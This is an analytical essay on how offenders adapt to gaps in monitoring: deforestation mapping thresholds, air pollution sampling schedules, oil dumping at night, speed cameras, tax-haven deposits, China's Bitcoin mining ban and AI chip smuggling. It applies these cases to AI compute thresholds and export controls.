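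For example, if other crime is twice as violent as clearing forest, violence falls as long as fewer than half of the people who stop clearing turn to other crime. Illegal clearing is already fairly violent, because people without secure legal title often use force to take or keep land.

Using the same municipalities, years and cloud method, the researchers found that each additional fine reduced the homicide rate the following year by 0.73 per 100,000 people, or 2.6% of the average. Given the average number of fines and the region's population, this comes to about 1,477 deaths prevented per year, a reduction they put at 15%. Homicide rates in the Amazon rose during the period, so the estimate means they would have risen further without enforcement.

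The headline figure includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, because officials in remote areas often misclassify homicides. If only deaths recorded as assaults are counted, the effect falls to 0.50 per 100,000 and is significant only at the 10% level. The same arithmetic then gives about 1,000 deaths prevented per year. Both totals assume that every fine, from the first onward, has the same effect, so they have the same weakness as the simulated forest losses.

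The fall in killings is a diffusion of benefits in Clarke and Weisburd's broader sense. By contrast, the Mexican crackdowns that Dell studied increased drug-related killings. Araujo and colleagues suggest that less forest clearing means fewer disputes over land, that visible officers discourage other crimes, and that enforcement disrupts illegal businesses that rely on force, but they can't separate these explanations.

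The result makes it unlikely that large numbers of people switched from clearing forest to more violent crime. It doesn't rule out a shift to offences such as fraud or smuggling, which would not appear in death records. The main analysis also doesn't test whether killings rose in neighbouring municipalities, so some of the violence may have moved there with the people responsible for it.

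## How offenders respond to gaps in monitoring

Most monitoring has gaps, and offenders can often find out where they are. Brazil's official deforestation map leaves out small clearings, many American air pollution monitors run only one day in six, and a speed camera affects a few hundred metres of road. Landowners, polluters and drivers have all adapted somewhat to these gaps, but this has usually undone only part of what the monitoring achieved.

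### Clearings too small for the map

PRODES, Brazil's annual map of Amazon deforestation, began as a scientific tool, but in 2008 the government also started using it for enforcement. It used the map to choose which municipalities would face credit restrictions, and officials matched new clearings to property records to identify the owners. However, PRODES counts only clearings of old-growth rainforest larger than 6.25 hectares, about nine football pitches. It leaves out clearings of dry forest and of forest that has grown back.

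*Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with Global Forest Change, a satellite dataset not used in enforcement. From 2002 to 2008 the two roughly agreed, averaging about 19,000 and 20,000 square kilometres of loss a year. From 2009 to 2013, PRODES recorded about 5,000 a year, while Global Forest Change recorded about 10,000 in most years and 15,000 in 2010 and 2012. Global Forest Change also showed 5,000 to 6,000 square kilometres a year of clearing in plots below the size limit, about as much as PRODES recorded in total after 2008.

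The two datasets differed most in northern Mato Grosso and north-eastern Pará, where soy, cattle and palm oil had made land valuable. Both states had begun requiring large landowners to register their properties, and many of these owners hired mapping experts to do it. Those experts would have known how PRODES classified each piece of land. Small farmers had less access to such advice and less reason to fear enforcement.

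Richards and colleagues divided the region into 4,931 squares, each 30 kilometres across, and compared how the two datasets changed after 2008. They estimate that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres of clearing because landowners had shifted it to places or plot sizes the system didn't count.

Their figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gain displacement cancelled. Clearing on the official map fell from 12,000 square kilometres in 2008 to about 5,000 a year, a total reduction of about 35,000 over five years. The missing 9,000 is about a quarter of that reduction. It is a little over a third if the starting point is 10,000, the approximate level Richards and colleagues give elsewhere for the end of the earlier decline. But if half of the fall from 12,000 had other causes, such as lower farm prices, displacement cancelled about half of what enforcement achieved.

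The 9,000 figure is disputed. Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues (2017) called the analysis biased and not very robust in *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?*, a reply in the same journal. Richards, Cohn and colleagues (2017) maintained in *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance* that PRODES was capturing a declining share of deforestation.

The decline matters most in that claim, because PRODES had always missed some clearing. In one Amazon reserve, *Spatial and Temporal Patterns of Deforestation in Rio Cajarí Extrative Reserve* (2012) found 3.72 times as much clearing as the official figure over 17 years, most of them before the government used the map for enforcement. Richards and colleagues report that clearing in dry and riverside forest stayed steady throughout, which suggests that enforcement didn't deter people there but isn't evidence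 that anyone moved there.

Richards and colleagues' third measure, fire counts, averaged less than half its earlier level from 2009 to 2013, but it peaked in 2010 and 2012, the same years as the peaks in Global Forest Change. *Non-deforestation drivers of fires are increasingly important sources of aerosol* (2019) found that fire counts varied a lot from year to year for reasons other than deforestation, so some of the extra loss in those two years may have been forest that burned by accident. Some landowners probably did adapt, but 9,000 square kilometres looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

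The dispute also affects the evidence that enforcement works. Assunção and colleagues estimated that increasing enforcement by half reduces clearing by 25%. They measured clearing with PRODES, so they would have counted a landowner who switched to small plots as having stopped.

*Achieving Brazil's Deforestation Target Will Reduce Fire and Deliver Air Quality* reported in 2022 that PRODES was using images with a resolution of 10 to 30 metres but still officially counted only clearings of at least 6.25 hectares. The images were fine enough to show much smaller clearings, so better cameras alone would not have closed this gap.

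### Did clearing move to the Cerrado?

Landowners could also have moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado, the savanna to its south and east, which PRODES's Amazon map doesn't cover. Richards and colleagues cite research showing that deforestation rose elsewhere in Brazil and in neighbouring countries as it fell in the Amazon. They call this suggestive evidence that the Amazon crackdown had an effect, and they recommend monitoring the Cerrado as well.

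The timing fits displacement, but high demand for soy and beef could have increased clearing in those places without any crackdown. Gandour found that clearing in one place raises the risk to forest only within about 50 kilometres, which also counts against movement over long distances. This objection is weaker in Mato Grosso, where the Amazon and the Cerrado meet and a soy company could expand in either. Movement to the Cerrado is therefore plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the Amazon's gain that movement cancelled. Measuring this would require comparing parts of the Cerrado that Amazon landowners could easily move to with similar parts that they couldn't.

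### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties meet its limits on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in the air. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that somebody has to change and take to a laboratory. Running a site every sixth day costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring, so the EPA lets many sites run every sixth day. It publishes each year's dates in advance.

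Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to measure particle pollution at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013, including on the five days of each six-day cycle when the monitors were off. The satellite measures particles by how much sunlight they block, so it doesn't depend on the monitors. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the rest, and the five unmonitored days didn't differ from one another. Few things other than the monitoring schedule follow a six-day cycle, so this is unusually clean evidence that people were responding to it.

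The difference grew to over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no difference at sites monitored daily, and no statistically significant difference at sites monitored every third day.

Polluters seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without making up for it on other days. Zou found that when the EPA stopped monitoring every sixth day at 490 sites, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others. This isn't displacement, but the benefit was small. A cut of 1.6% on one day in six lowers average pollution by only about 0.3%, so the monitor readings overstated the improvement sixfold.

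Zou's design can't show what share of the Clean Air Act's total benefit was lost, because the Act may also have reduced pollution on every day of the monitoring cycle.

Local governments appear to have played a part, since they face penalties when a county exceeds the limits. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Across 346 areas, they were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. They also operate many of the monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with signs of strategic shutdowns. AI laws that rely on developers to report their own compute could face the same problem.

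### Oil discharges after dark

Coast Guard aircraft patrol the Dutch part of the North Sea for ships that illegally discharge oil. Their radar detects spots on the water by day and night, but after dark the crew cannot confirm by eye that a spot is oil, so a shipowner can contest the evidence in court. This makes conviction less likely at night and lowers the expected fine.

Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, examined records of these surveillance flights from 1992 to 2011. He found that oil discharges increased suddenly after sunset throughout the year, which suggests that crews were evading detection. A daily routine would not explain this pattern, because it would follow the clock, and sunset comes several hours later in summer than in winter.

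An earlier version, *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2015), found this shift to night-time dumping only after 1999, when the rules had become stricter. Total discharges had already fallen considerably, so the amount that moved to the night was small in absolute terms. Neither version's summary gives that amount as a share of the overall reduction. In *Half a million liters of oil dumped annually in North Sea*, a news report on a 20-year Dutch study, McDaid reported that illegal discharges had fallen by over three quarters since 1992, even though most of the remaining dumping happened at night. Stricter international rules and better port facilities for unloading waste oil probably contributed to the fall, along with aerial monitoring.

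Vollaard concludes that mild penalties can strongly influence what crews do, even if the crews have very little chance of getting caught. In neighbouring Belgium, surveillance aircraft flew for only 185 hours in 2025, about 2% of the year, and documented 13 oil spills, according to the Institute of Natural Sciences' *North Sea aerial surveillance in 2025*.

### Driving past a speed camera

Drivers tend to brake before a fixed camera and speed up again after it. Researchers call this the kangaroo effect, a name that Marciano (2015) traces to a 1997 study by Rune Elvik. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, measured it at two sites in Belgium by recording speeds at five points from 3 kilometres before each camera to 3.8 kilometres after it. Average speed fell by 6.4 kilometres an hour at the camera, but hardly at all before or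 beyond it.

Braking and accelerating near cameras might itself cause crashes. Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, looked for such crashes in records of collisions around more than 2,500 fixed cameras in Britain, where cameras are bright yellow and signs warn drivers about them. Authorities put cameras where crashes are common, which would bias a simple comparison with other roads, so Tang compared places that had just received a camera with places that would receive one later.

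Collisions within 500 metres of a camera fell by between 17% and 39%, depending on the method, and deaths fell by 58% to 68%. The benefit disappeared beyond about 700 metres. Past 1.5 kilometres, collisions, serious injuries and deaths rose slightly, but Tang describes the increase as quite small compared with the reduction near the camera.

Even a small rebound could make a camera not worth its cost. Tang estimates that a camera brings benefits of about £439,000 a year and costs £418,000, mostly in delays to drivers. The benefits include only crashes prevented within 500 metres, so if the rebound cancelled more than about 5% of the benefits, the camera would cost more than it saved.

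Other research finds less reason to worry. Høye (2014), in *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, combined 63 estimates from 15 studies of speed cameras and found that they reduced crashes by about 20%. The benefit shrank with distance, and drivers did brake and accelerate around the cameras, but Høye found no harmful effect on crashes. Crashes sometimes moved to other roads as drivers changed their routes, but this seemed uncommon. In Norway, the research institute TØI also found that injury crashes around cameras installed since 2004 fell, by 32% on medium-length stretches of road and by 9% on long ones. The reduction is smaller on long stretches because they include more of the road where drivers have sped up again.

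Average-speed cameras remove much of the reason to speed up between cameras. One camera records a car entering a section of road, another records it leaving, and the system calculates its average speed. On a 10-kilometre section with a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who covers the first half at 125 has to average no more than about 83 over the second half to avoid a fine, and so arrives no earlier than someone who kept to the limit.

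*Automated section speed control on motorways* (De Pauw and colleagues, 2014) found that section control cameras reduced average speed by 5.84 kilometres an hour. This was slightly less than the reduction at the fixed cameras, but it applied along the enforced section, and speeds also fell before and after the section. Høye found an average crash reduction of 30%, based on only four studies.

Owen, Ursachi and Allsop (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain*, studied 25 sites totalling 294 kilometres. Fatal and serious collisions fell by 36.4%, with a 95% range of 25% to 46%. This estimate adjusts for the national decline in crashes and for authorities often choosing a site after an unusually bad period, when crashes would probably have fallen even without cameras. At a small group of sites that authorities considered but did not equip with cameras, collisions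 fell by only 3%.

There is also evidence that the benefits extend beyond the enforced section. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that injury crashes in Norway fell by 46% over the next three kilometres. Drivers still know where monitoring ends, but those who have held a steady speed for several minutes may have less reason to accelerate than those who have just braked for a camera.

### Compute thresholds as a gap in size

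Offenders adapted in nearly all of these cases, but the evidence doesn't show that adaptation cancelled the whole gain in any of them. The road studies support this best, because they measured crashes on both sides of the boundary. The Amazon estimate is disputed, and the studies of air pollution and oil don't give the share of the total gain that was lost. The pattern may not always hold. In Gandour's simulation of protected land in the Amazon, displacement seems to have cancelled the whole gain. Offenders there had plenty of similar unprotected forest nearby, whereas a driver who speeds up after a camera gains only a few seconds.

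A compute threshold creates a gap much like the 6.25-hectare limit on Brazil's map. The thresholds are public, at 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California, and a developer that stays below one normally avoids the extra duties without breaking any law, unlike someone who illegally clears a small plot. But the AI Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, which makes it more like a camera that measures average speed over a stretch of road than one that measures speed at a single point.

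Staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP also usually means building a less capable model, because the model is trained with less compute. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut about a sixth of it to stay under the threshold, but one planning 10^26 would have to cut nine tenths. If developers do respond to the threshold, it should therefore mostly be those whose models would otherwise end up just above it. Companies competing to build the most capable model would have little to gain from staying below it.

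There is no published evidence that developers keep models just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and nobody seems to have tested for it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of addressing risks, but this is a prediction by a company that develops AI models itself.

Economists would normally test for this by looking for bunching, which means unusually many models just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. The available data are too imprecise for that test. The research group Epoch AI lists models that it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but it marks many of the estimates as low-precision. For example, it based its figure of 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus on the model's benchmark scores. If the true amount were half that, the model would be below the threshold.

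Many developers have trained models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they did so before the EU's duties applied, when they had little reason to avoid it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models had exceeded the threshold by April 2025, and that two had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The forecast extends past trends and doesn't allow for developers changing their behaviour in response to the law.

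Researchers could detect adaptation in the studies of forests and air pollution because they had a second measurement that enforcement didn't depend on. Regulators have nothing similar for AI training. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, neither the AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order set up an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Without one, a cluster of reported totals just under 10^25 could mean that developers trained smaller models or underreported their compute.

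The EU could also change its regulatory threshold for AI models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes arguments for raising the threshold, which would reduce the burden of regulation, and for lowering it, which would recognise that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how to build strong models with less compute. Raising it would leave more models in the gap.

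In the EU, however, a developer that stays below the threshold may still face the duties, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Developers gain less from stopping just short of 10^25 FLOP if the Commission is more willing to use this power.

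## How bank deposits and Bitcoin mining moved across borders

When governments pursued hidden bank deposits one treaty at a time, the money mostly moved to other tax havens. Much more of it returned to its owners' home countries once nearly every financial centre had joined the same reporting system. Bitcoin mining largely stopped in China within weeks of a ban in 2021, grew quickly abroad, and then partly resumed in China in secret. Both activities cross borders far more easily than burglary or forest clearing, so they are a better guide to whether AI training would leave a monitored country.

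### Treaties that covered one haven at a time

Tax havens attract foreigners' money partly by keeping it secret from the tax authorities in the owners' home countries. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. By the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300.

Under these treaties, countries shared information only on request. French officials could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer whom they already had good reason to suspect, but they couldn't ask for a list of French customers, so the chance of detection stayed low. From 2006 to 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under all its tax treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

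Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured how depositors responded. They obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements on how much residents of each country had on deposit in 13 havens each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They could then see, for example, how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the two countries signed a treaty, and compare that with changes in deposits that no treaty covered.

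A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Some of this money belonged to companies that had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of it, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%. But total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty, but had no such effect in havens with which it had one.

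These estimates imply that displacement was almost complete. Suppose a haven holds 10% of French offshore deposits. A treaty with France would reduce its deposits by 11 to 14%, depending on the statistical model, or 1.1 to 1.4% of all French offshore deposits. Deposits in the other havens would rise by about 1.2%, or 1.1% of all French offshore deposits. This rise would offset roughly 80 to 100% of the fall.

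The rise in deposits in other havens is the less certain half of this calculation, because it is significant only at the 10% level. It also disappears when Johannesen and Zucman control for everything that changed from year to year in each depositor's country and in each haven. Those controls remove most of the variation that the estimate relies on, so they weaken the result but don't refute it. Depositors could also have left their money where it was and started declaring it. In Switzerland, the share of interest that EU residents declared rose, but no faster among residents of countries with a new treaty than among those of countries without one.

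Depositors also moved their money before treaties entered into force, which usually took three to five quarters from signature. The decline in deposits was clear after two. In secret recordings of one of France's richest people, her wealth manager suggested moving $160 million from two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. He thought it too risky either to leave the money where it was or to bring it home. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

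### What changed with automatic reporting

The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD drew up in 2014, removed the need for prior suspicion. Banks identify their foreign customers, including many who hold accounts through companies, and report their balances and income to the bank's government every year. That government then passes the reports to each customer's home country. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 countries and territories now take part, including all the sizeable traditional tax havens.

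Early research found that deposits in havens fell, but did not always find that the money returned home. Casi, Spengel and Stage estimated a fall of 11.5%, with some deposits moving to the United States, which had not joined the automatic exchange of bank information, according to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) estimated that automatic exchange reduced deposits by an average of 25%, much more than exchange on request had. Langenmayr and Zyska (2021) reported that several studies had found evaders relocating their money or buying assets that banks don't report.

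Better data have since led to a different conclusion. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks to Danish tax, wealth and bank transfer records. They compared transfers to Danes from their own accounts in havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees, which the new rules gave nobody a reason to change. Both moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others. The recipients' declared wealth rose one for one with the transfers, so the money had been hidden before.

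Boas and colleagues estimate that owners moved about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden back to their home countries. Owners declared another 20% without moving it, and a further 10% is undeclared but visible to auditors. The remaining 30% or so is still hidden from auditors, and the estimated tax loss is about 70% smaller than it would have been.

The estimate could miss some displaced wealth, such as money that Danes moved into foreign property or American accounts, because Boas and colleagues add up only the wealth that foreign banks reported, the wealth they should have reported and the wealth that returned to Denmark. But an independent estimate based on international investment statistics gives a similar total for hidden wealth, which suggests that the missing amount is not very large.

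Denmark also has a well-funded tax authority. Studies in France, South Africa and Colombia have found large improvements too. But the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?* describes many taxpayers who still don't declare their foreign income, apparently because officials rarely check it against the banks' reports.

The new system was automatic and nearly universal, while the treaties had been neither. Researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a higher chance of detection and how much from there being fewer places left to move deposits.

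### The gaps that remained

Some of the money moved into property. The standard covers bank accounts and securities but not property, and foreign companies could buy British property without naming their owners. In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) compared purchases by companies from havens whose users mostly lived in participating countries with purchases by companies from other havens. Purchases by the two groups had followed similar trends for 14 years but diverged just after the standard was introduced. Between 2013 and 2016, an extra £16 billion to £19 billion went into property in England and Wales. Bomare and Le Guern Herry extrapolate that 24 to 27% of the money that left havens because of the standard went into property worldwide, but the British market may not be typical because it is unusually attractive to foreign buyers.

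Britain later narrowed this gap with a 2022 law that required offshore companies owning British property to name their ultimate owners in a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad?*, found that property purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. They found no strong evidence that buyers switched to using suspicious British companies, although some owners remained hidden.

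The United States remains the largest geographical gap in the automatic exchange of account information. It receives information about Americans' foreign accounts under its own law but gives other countries much less in return, and its banks don't have to report who is behind an account in a company's name. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, estimate that Latin Americans keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Automatic exchange formally covers 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but this drops to 44% if accounts in the United States count as secret. Formal coverage is almost complete for Europeans and North Americans, compared with 63% for sub-Saharan Africa and 52% for the Middle East and North Africa.

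Banks in participating countries don't always report either. Boas and colleagues identified Danes who had sent money to or from their own foreign accounts in two consecutive years, so they certainly had one. They estimate, after allowing for reports that officials couldn't match to a person, that banks filed no report on 30% of these people, who held 17% of the group's foreign wealth. Danish officials can't audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore loses no tax if the bank fails to report. A regulator relying on foreign cloud providers for compute records would face the same problem.

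Despite all this, offshore wealth has stayed at around 10% of world GDP since 2001. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about $13 trillion in 2023. Switzerland's share of this wealth fell from almost half before the 2008 financial crisis to 22%, while Hong Kong's rose from 4% in 2001 to 20%, partly because Asia's economies grew. Owners failed to declare 90 to 95% of offshore wealth in 2007, but tax authorities can now see far more of it. Counting what has moved abroad can therefore greatly overstate evasion. The same would be true of training runs, since a developer may train a model abroad and still meet its legal duties.

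### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Whoever solves it adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the total number of guesses all miners make per second. Researchers measure it in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second.

In June 2021 the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining. The world's hashrate fell by 38% that month, roughly China's share at the time, and Rauchs (2021) concluded in *Geographic shift* that Chinese miners had stopped all at once. By December the world's hashrate had nearly returned to its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it reached a new record.

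The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates where this computing takes place:

| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* notes that China's share of Bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. Comparing 2019 with 2022 would therefore overstate the ban's effect.

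The recovery also mixes displacement with ordinary growth. The Cambridge figures imply a world total of about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021. If the total was similar in April, Chinese miners had about 69 and the rest of the world had 80. By January 2022, China had about 40 and the rest of the world had 148. Mining abroad therefore grew by more than twice what China lost, which means much of that growth can't have been displaced Chinese activity. Some Chinese machines went overseas and some of the growth was replacement by other miners, but the data don't show who owns the machines in Texas or Kazakhstan. There is also no control area, because miners everywhere compete in the same market.

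That competition makes Bitcoin an extreme case. The network pays out new bitcoins at a roughly fixed rate, however many computers take part. When 38% of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine can expect to earn about 61% more once the network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle. The ban therefore automatically raised the reward for mining elsewhere. AI training has no such mechanism, although a developer might gain customers if a rival stopped.

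Mining in Kazakhstan, one of the host countries, peaked in October 2021. Power cuts and an internet shutdown then interrupted it, and the government raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones.

### What the mining map can't locate

The Cambridge researchers get miners' locations from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Each location is based on the internet address from which the miner connects to the pool, so a miner can disguise it by connecting through another country. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany each appeared to have more than 4% of the world's hashrate, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either.

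China's figures have the same problem. Its reported hashrate went from zero in August to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) explains that nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. More likely, many miners had been working secretly in China while appearing to be abroad, and stopped disguising their location as they grew more confident.

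Disguised locations can't explain the 38% fall in the world total, however, because researchers estimate the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. Most Chinese machines must have stopped in June. Some probably restarted in China over the following two months, so the map overstated both how much mining had ended there and how much had moved abroad.

More recent figures are less useful for this purpose. A Cambridge survey published in April 2025 put the United States' share of Bitcoin mining at 75.4%, Canada's at 7.1% and Kazakhstan's at 2.6%, according to Blockchaining's *The United States Absorbed Most of the World's Bitcoin Mining*. The survey covered 49 firms with about 48% of the world's hashrate. Spark's *Bitcoin Mining Geography* notes that it overstated the American share because American firms were more eager to take part. Firms mining illegally in China probably didn't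 answer the survey, so it can't show how much covert mining continues there.

### How mobile AI training is by comparison

| | Bank deposits | Bitcoin mining | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | A transfer and some paperwork | Shipping machines, finding cheap power, and income lost in between | Low for a developer that rents chips, high for one that owns a data centre |
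| Willing hosts | Dozens under the treaties, far fewer under automatic reporting | Several, though Kazakhstan became less welcoming | Few places with enough chips |
| Speed | Clear after two quarters | Machines off within weeks, world total restored in about six months | Not yet observed |

Data transfer times would do little to prevent a training run from moving abroad. The 15 trillion tokens of text in the earlier example take up about 60 terabytes, at four bytes per token. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them to another continent in about 13 hours. Sending back the finished model, with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take under three minutes.

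AI computers are harder to move than bank deposits. Like Bitcoin mining, AI training depends on specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a developer that owns its hardware would have to ship it or build again elsewhere. A developer that rents chips can leave them behind, so its position is closer to a depositor's. But it still needs a host with thousands of spare chips, whereas a bank can accept another deposit without building anything. Much of South-East Asia's new capacity is already reserved, so a training run might have to wait for chips even if its data could be transferred overnight.

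Owners of AI chips also have more reason to stay than miners had. A Bitcoin machine can do almost nothing except mine, so a Chinese owner had to move it, sell it, hide it or write it off. An owner of AI chips could give up large training runs and still earn money at home by running finished models or serving other customers.

Bitcoin mining machines work independently, so China's covert miners could scatter small groups of them across many sites. A frontier training run usually needs its chips close together, so a similar covert return is much more plausible for smaller runs that reproduce older capabilities.

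Anonymity is also less useful to most AI developers. A Bitcoin miner can be paid for solving the network's puzzle without giving a name, and a depositor can hide behind a company, but a commercial AI developer needs investors, engineers and customers who know who it is. A government or private group that intends to use a model in secret doesn't have this constraint, and could value an unmonitored location as much as a tax evader does.

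The two cases also differ in what the authorities demanded. Chinese miners could comply only by stopping. Danish account holders could pay what they owed and keep the rest of their money, and most of the hidden wealth ended up declared or back in Denmark. Developers subject to a compute threshold could also comply and carry on. But the Danes complied when nearly every bank they might have moved to was about to start reporting. A developer would be in a similar position only if most countries with enough chips adopted the same rules.

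## Where AI computing went after the chip export controls

US export controls on AI chips are more direct evidence than the analogies of bank deposits and Bitcoin mining, because they have restricted AI compute itself since October 2022. Buyers in China turned to weaker chips that were still legal, smuggled in better ones and rented chips in other countries. Smuggled and rented chips now probably provide more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, but their total is still far below American capacity.

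### How export controls differ from monitoring

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has described the October 2022 controls, and the tighter ones of October 2023, as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Exporters need a licence, which the government can refuse. Export controls should therefore cause more displacement than monitoring with fines would, because a monitored developer can continue by following the rules, while a buyer who has been refused chips doesn't have that option.

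The penalties also fall on different people. The United States can prosecute an exporter or a middleman, but it has little power over a buyer in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad without breaking US law, as long as it was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a prohibited purpose. Offshore rental was therefore a legal way to get the same computing power rather than crime displacement in the strict sense.

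### Weaker chips, then smuggled ones

Nvidia first responded by designing chips that fell just inside the limits. When the October 2023 rules covered those too, it introduced a weaker model, the H20. By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined computing power was about 220,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that measures a chip's raw speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

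This shows that at least one company in the AI industry will design a product to stay just under a threshold.

In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 too. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. Epoch AI puts this at about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, because many were B200s, a far more powerful model. If the H20 imports were spread evenly over about a year, they would come to around 55,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Smugglers may therefore have replaced most of the raw computing speed that the new restriction kept out.

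That comparison is rough because some smuggling would have happened anyway, and the B200 was just becoming available, which gave smugglers something new to sell. Comparing chips by raw speed also undervalues the H20, which is better at running finished models than at training new ones. But demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after the United States lifted the restriction in July, as would be expected if buyers were switching between legal and illegal supplies. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the black market recovered.

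### Estimating how much smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates of the same quantity.

One estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It mostly guesses the detection rate, using a central value of 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million.

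The other estimate uses reporting from inside China on how many sellers there are and how much they sell. It multiplies the number of sellers, perhaps 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then adds chips that users imported without a dealer. Its central figure is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on diversion.

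Both ranges are very wide, so their overlap is only mildly reassuring. Two earlier estimates, by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, also broadly agree, but the estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to 1.5 million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 through 2025. Part of the difference could be chips that arrived in 2026.

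Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, an increase of about two thirds. Their total computing power tripled because smugglers had switched to newer models, so counting chips alone would miss most of the growth in computing power.

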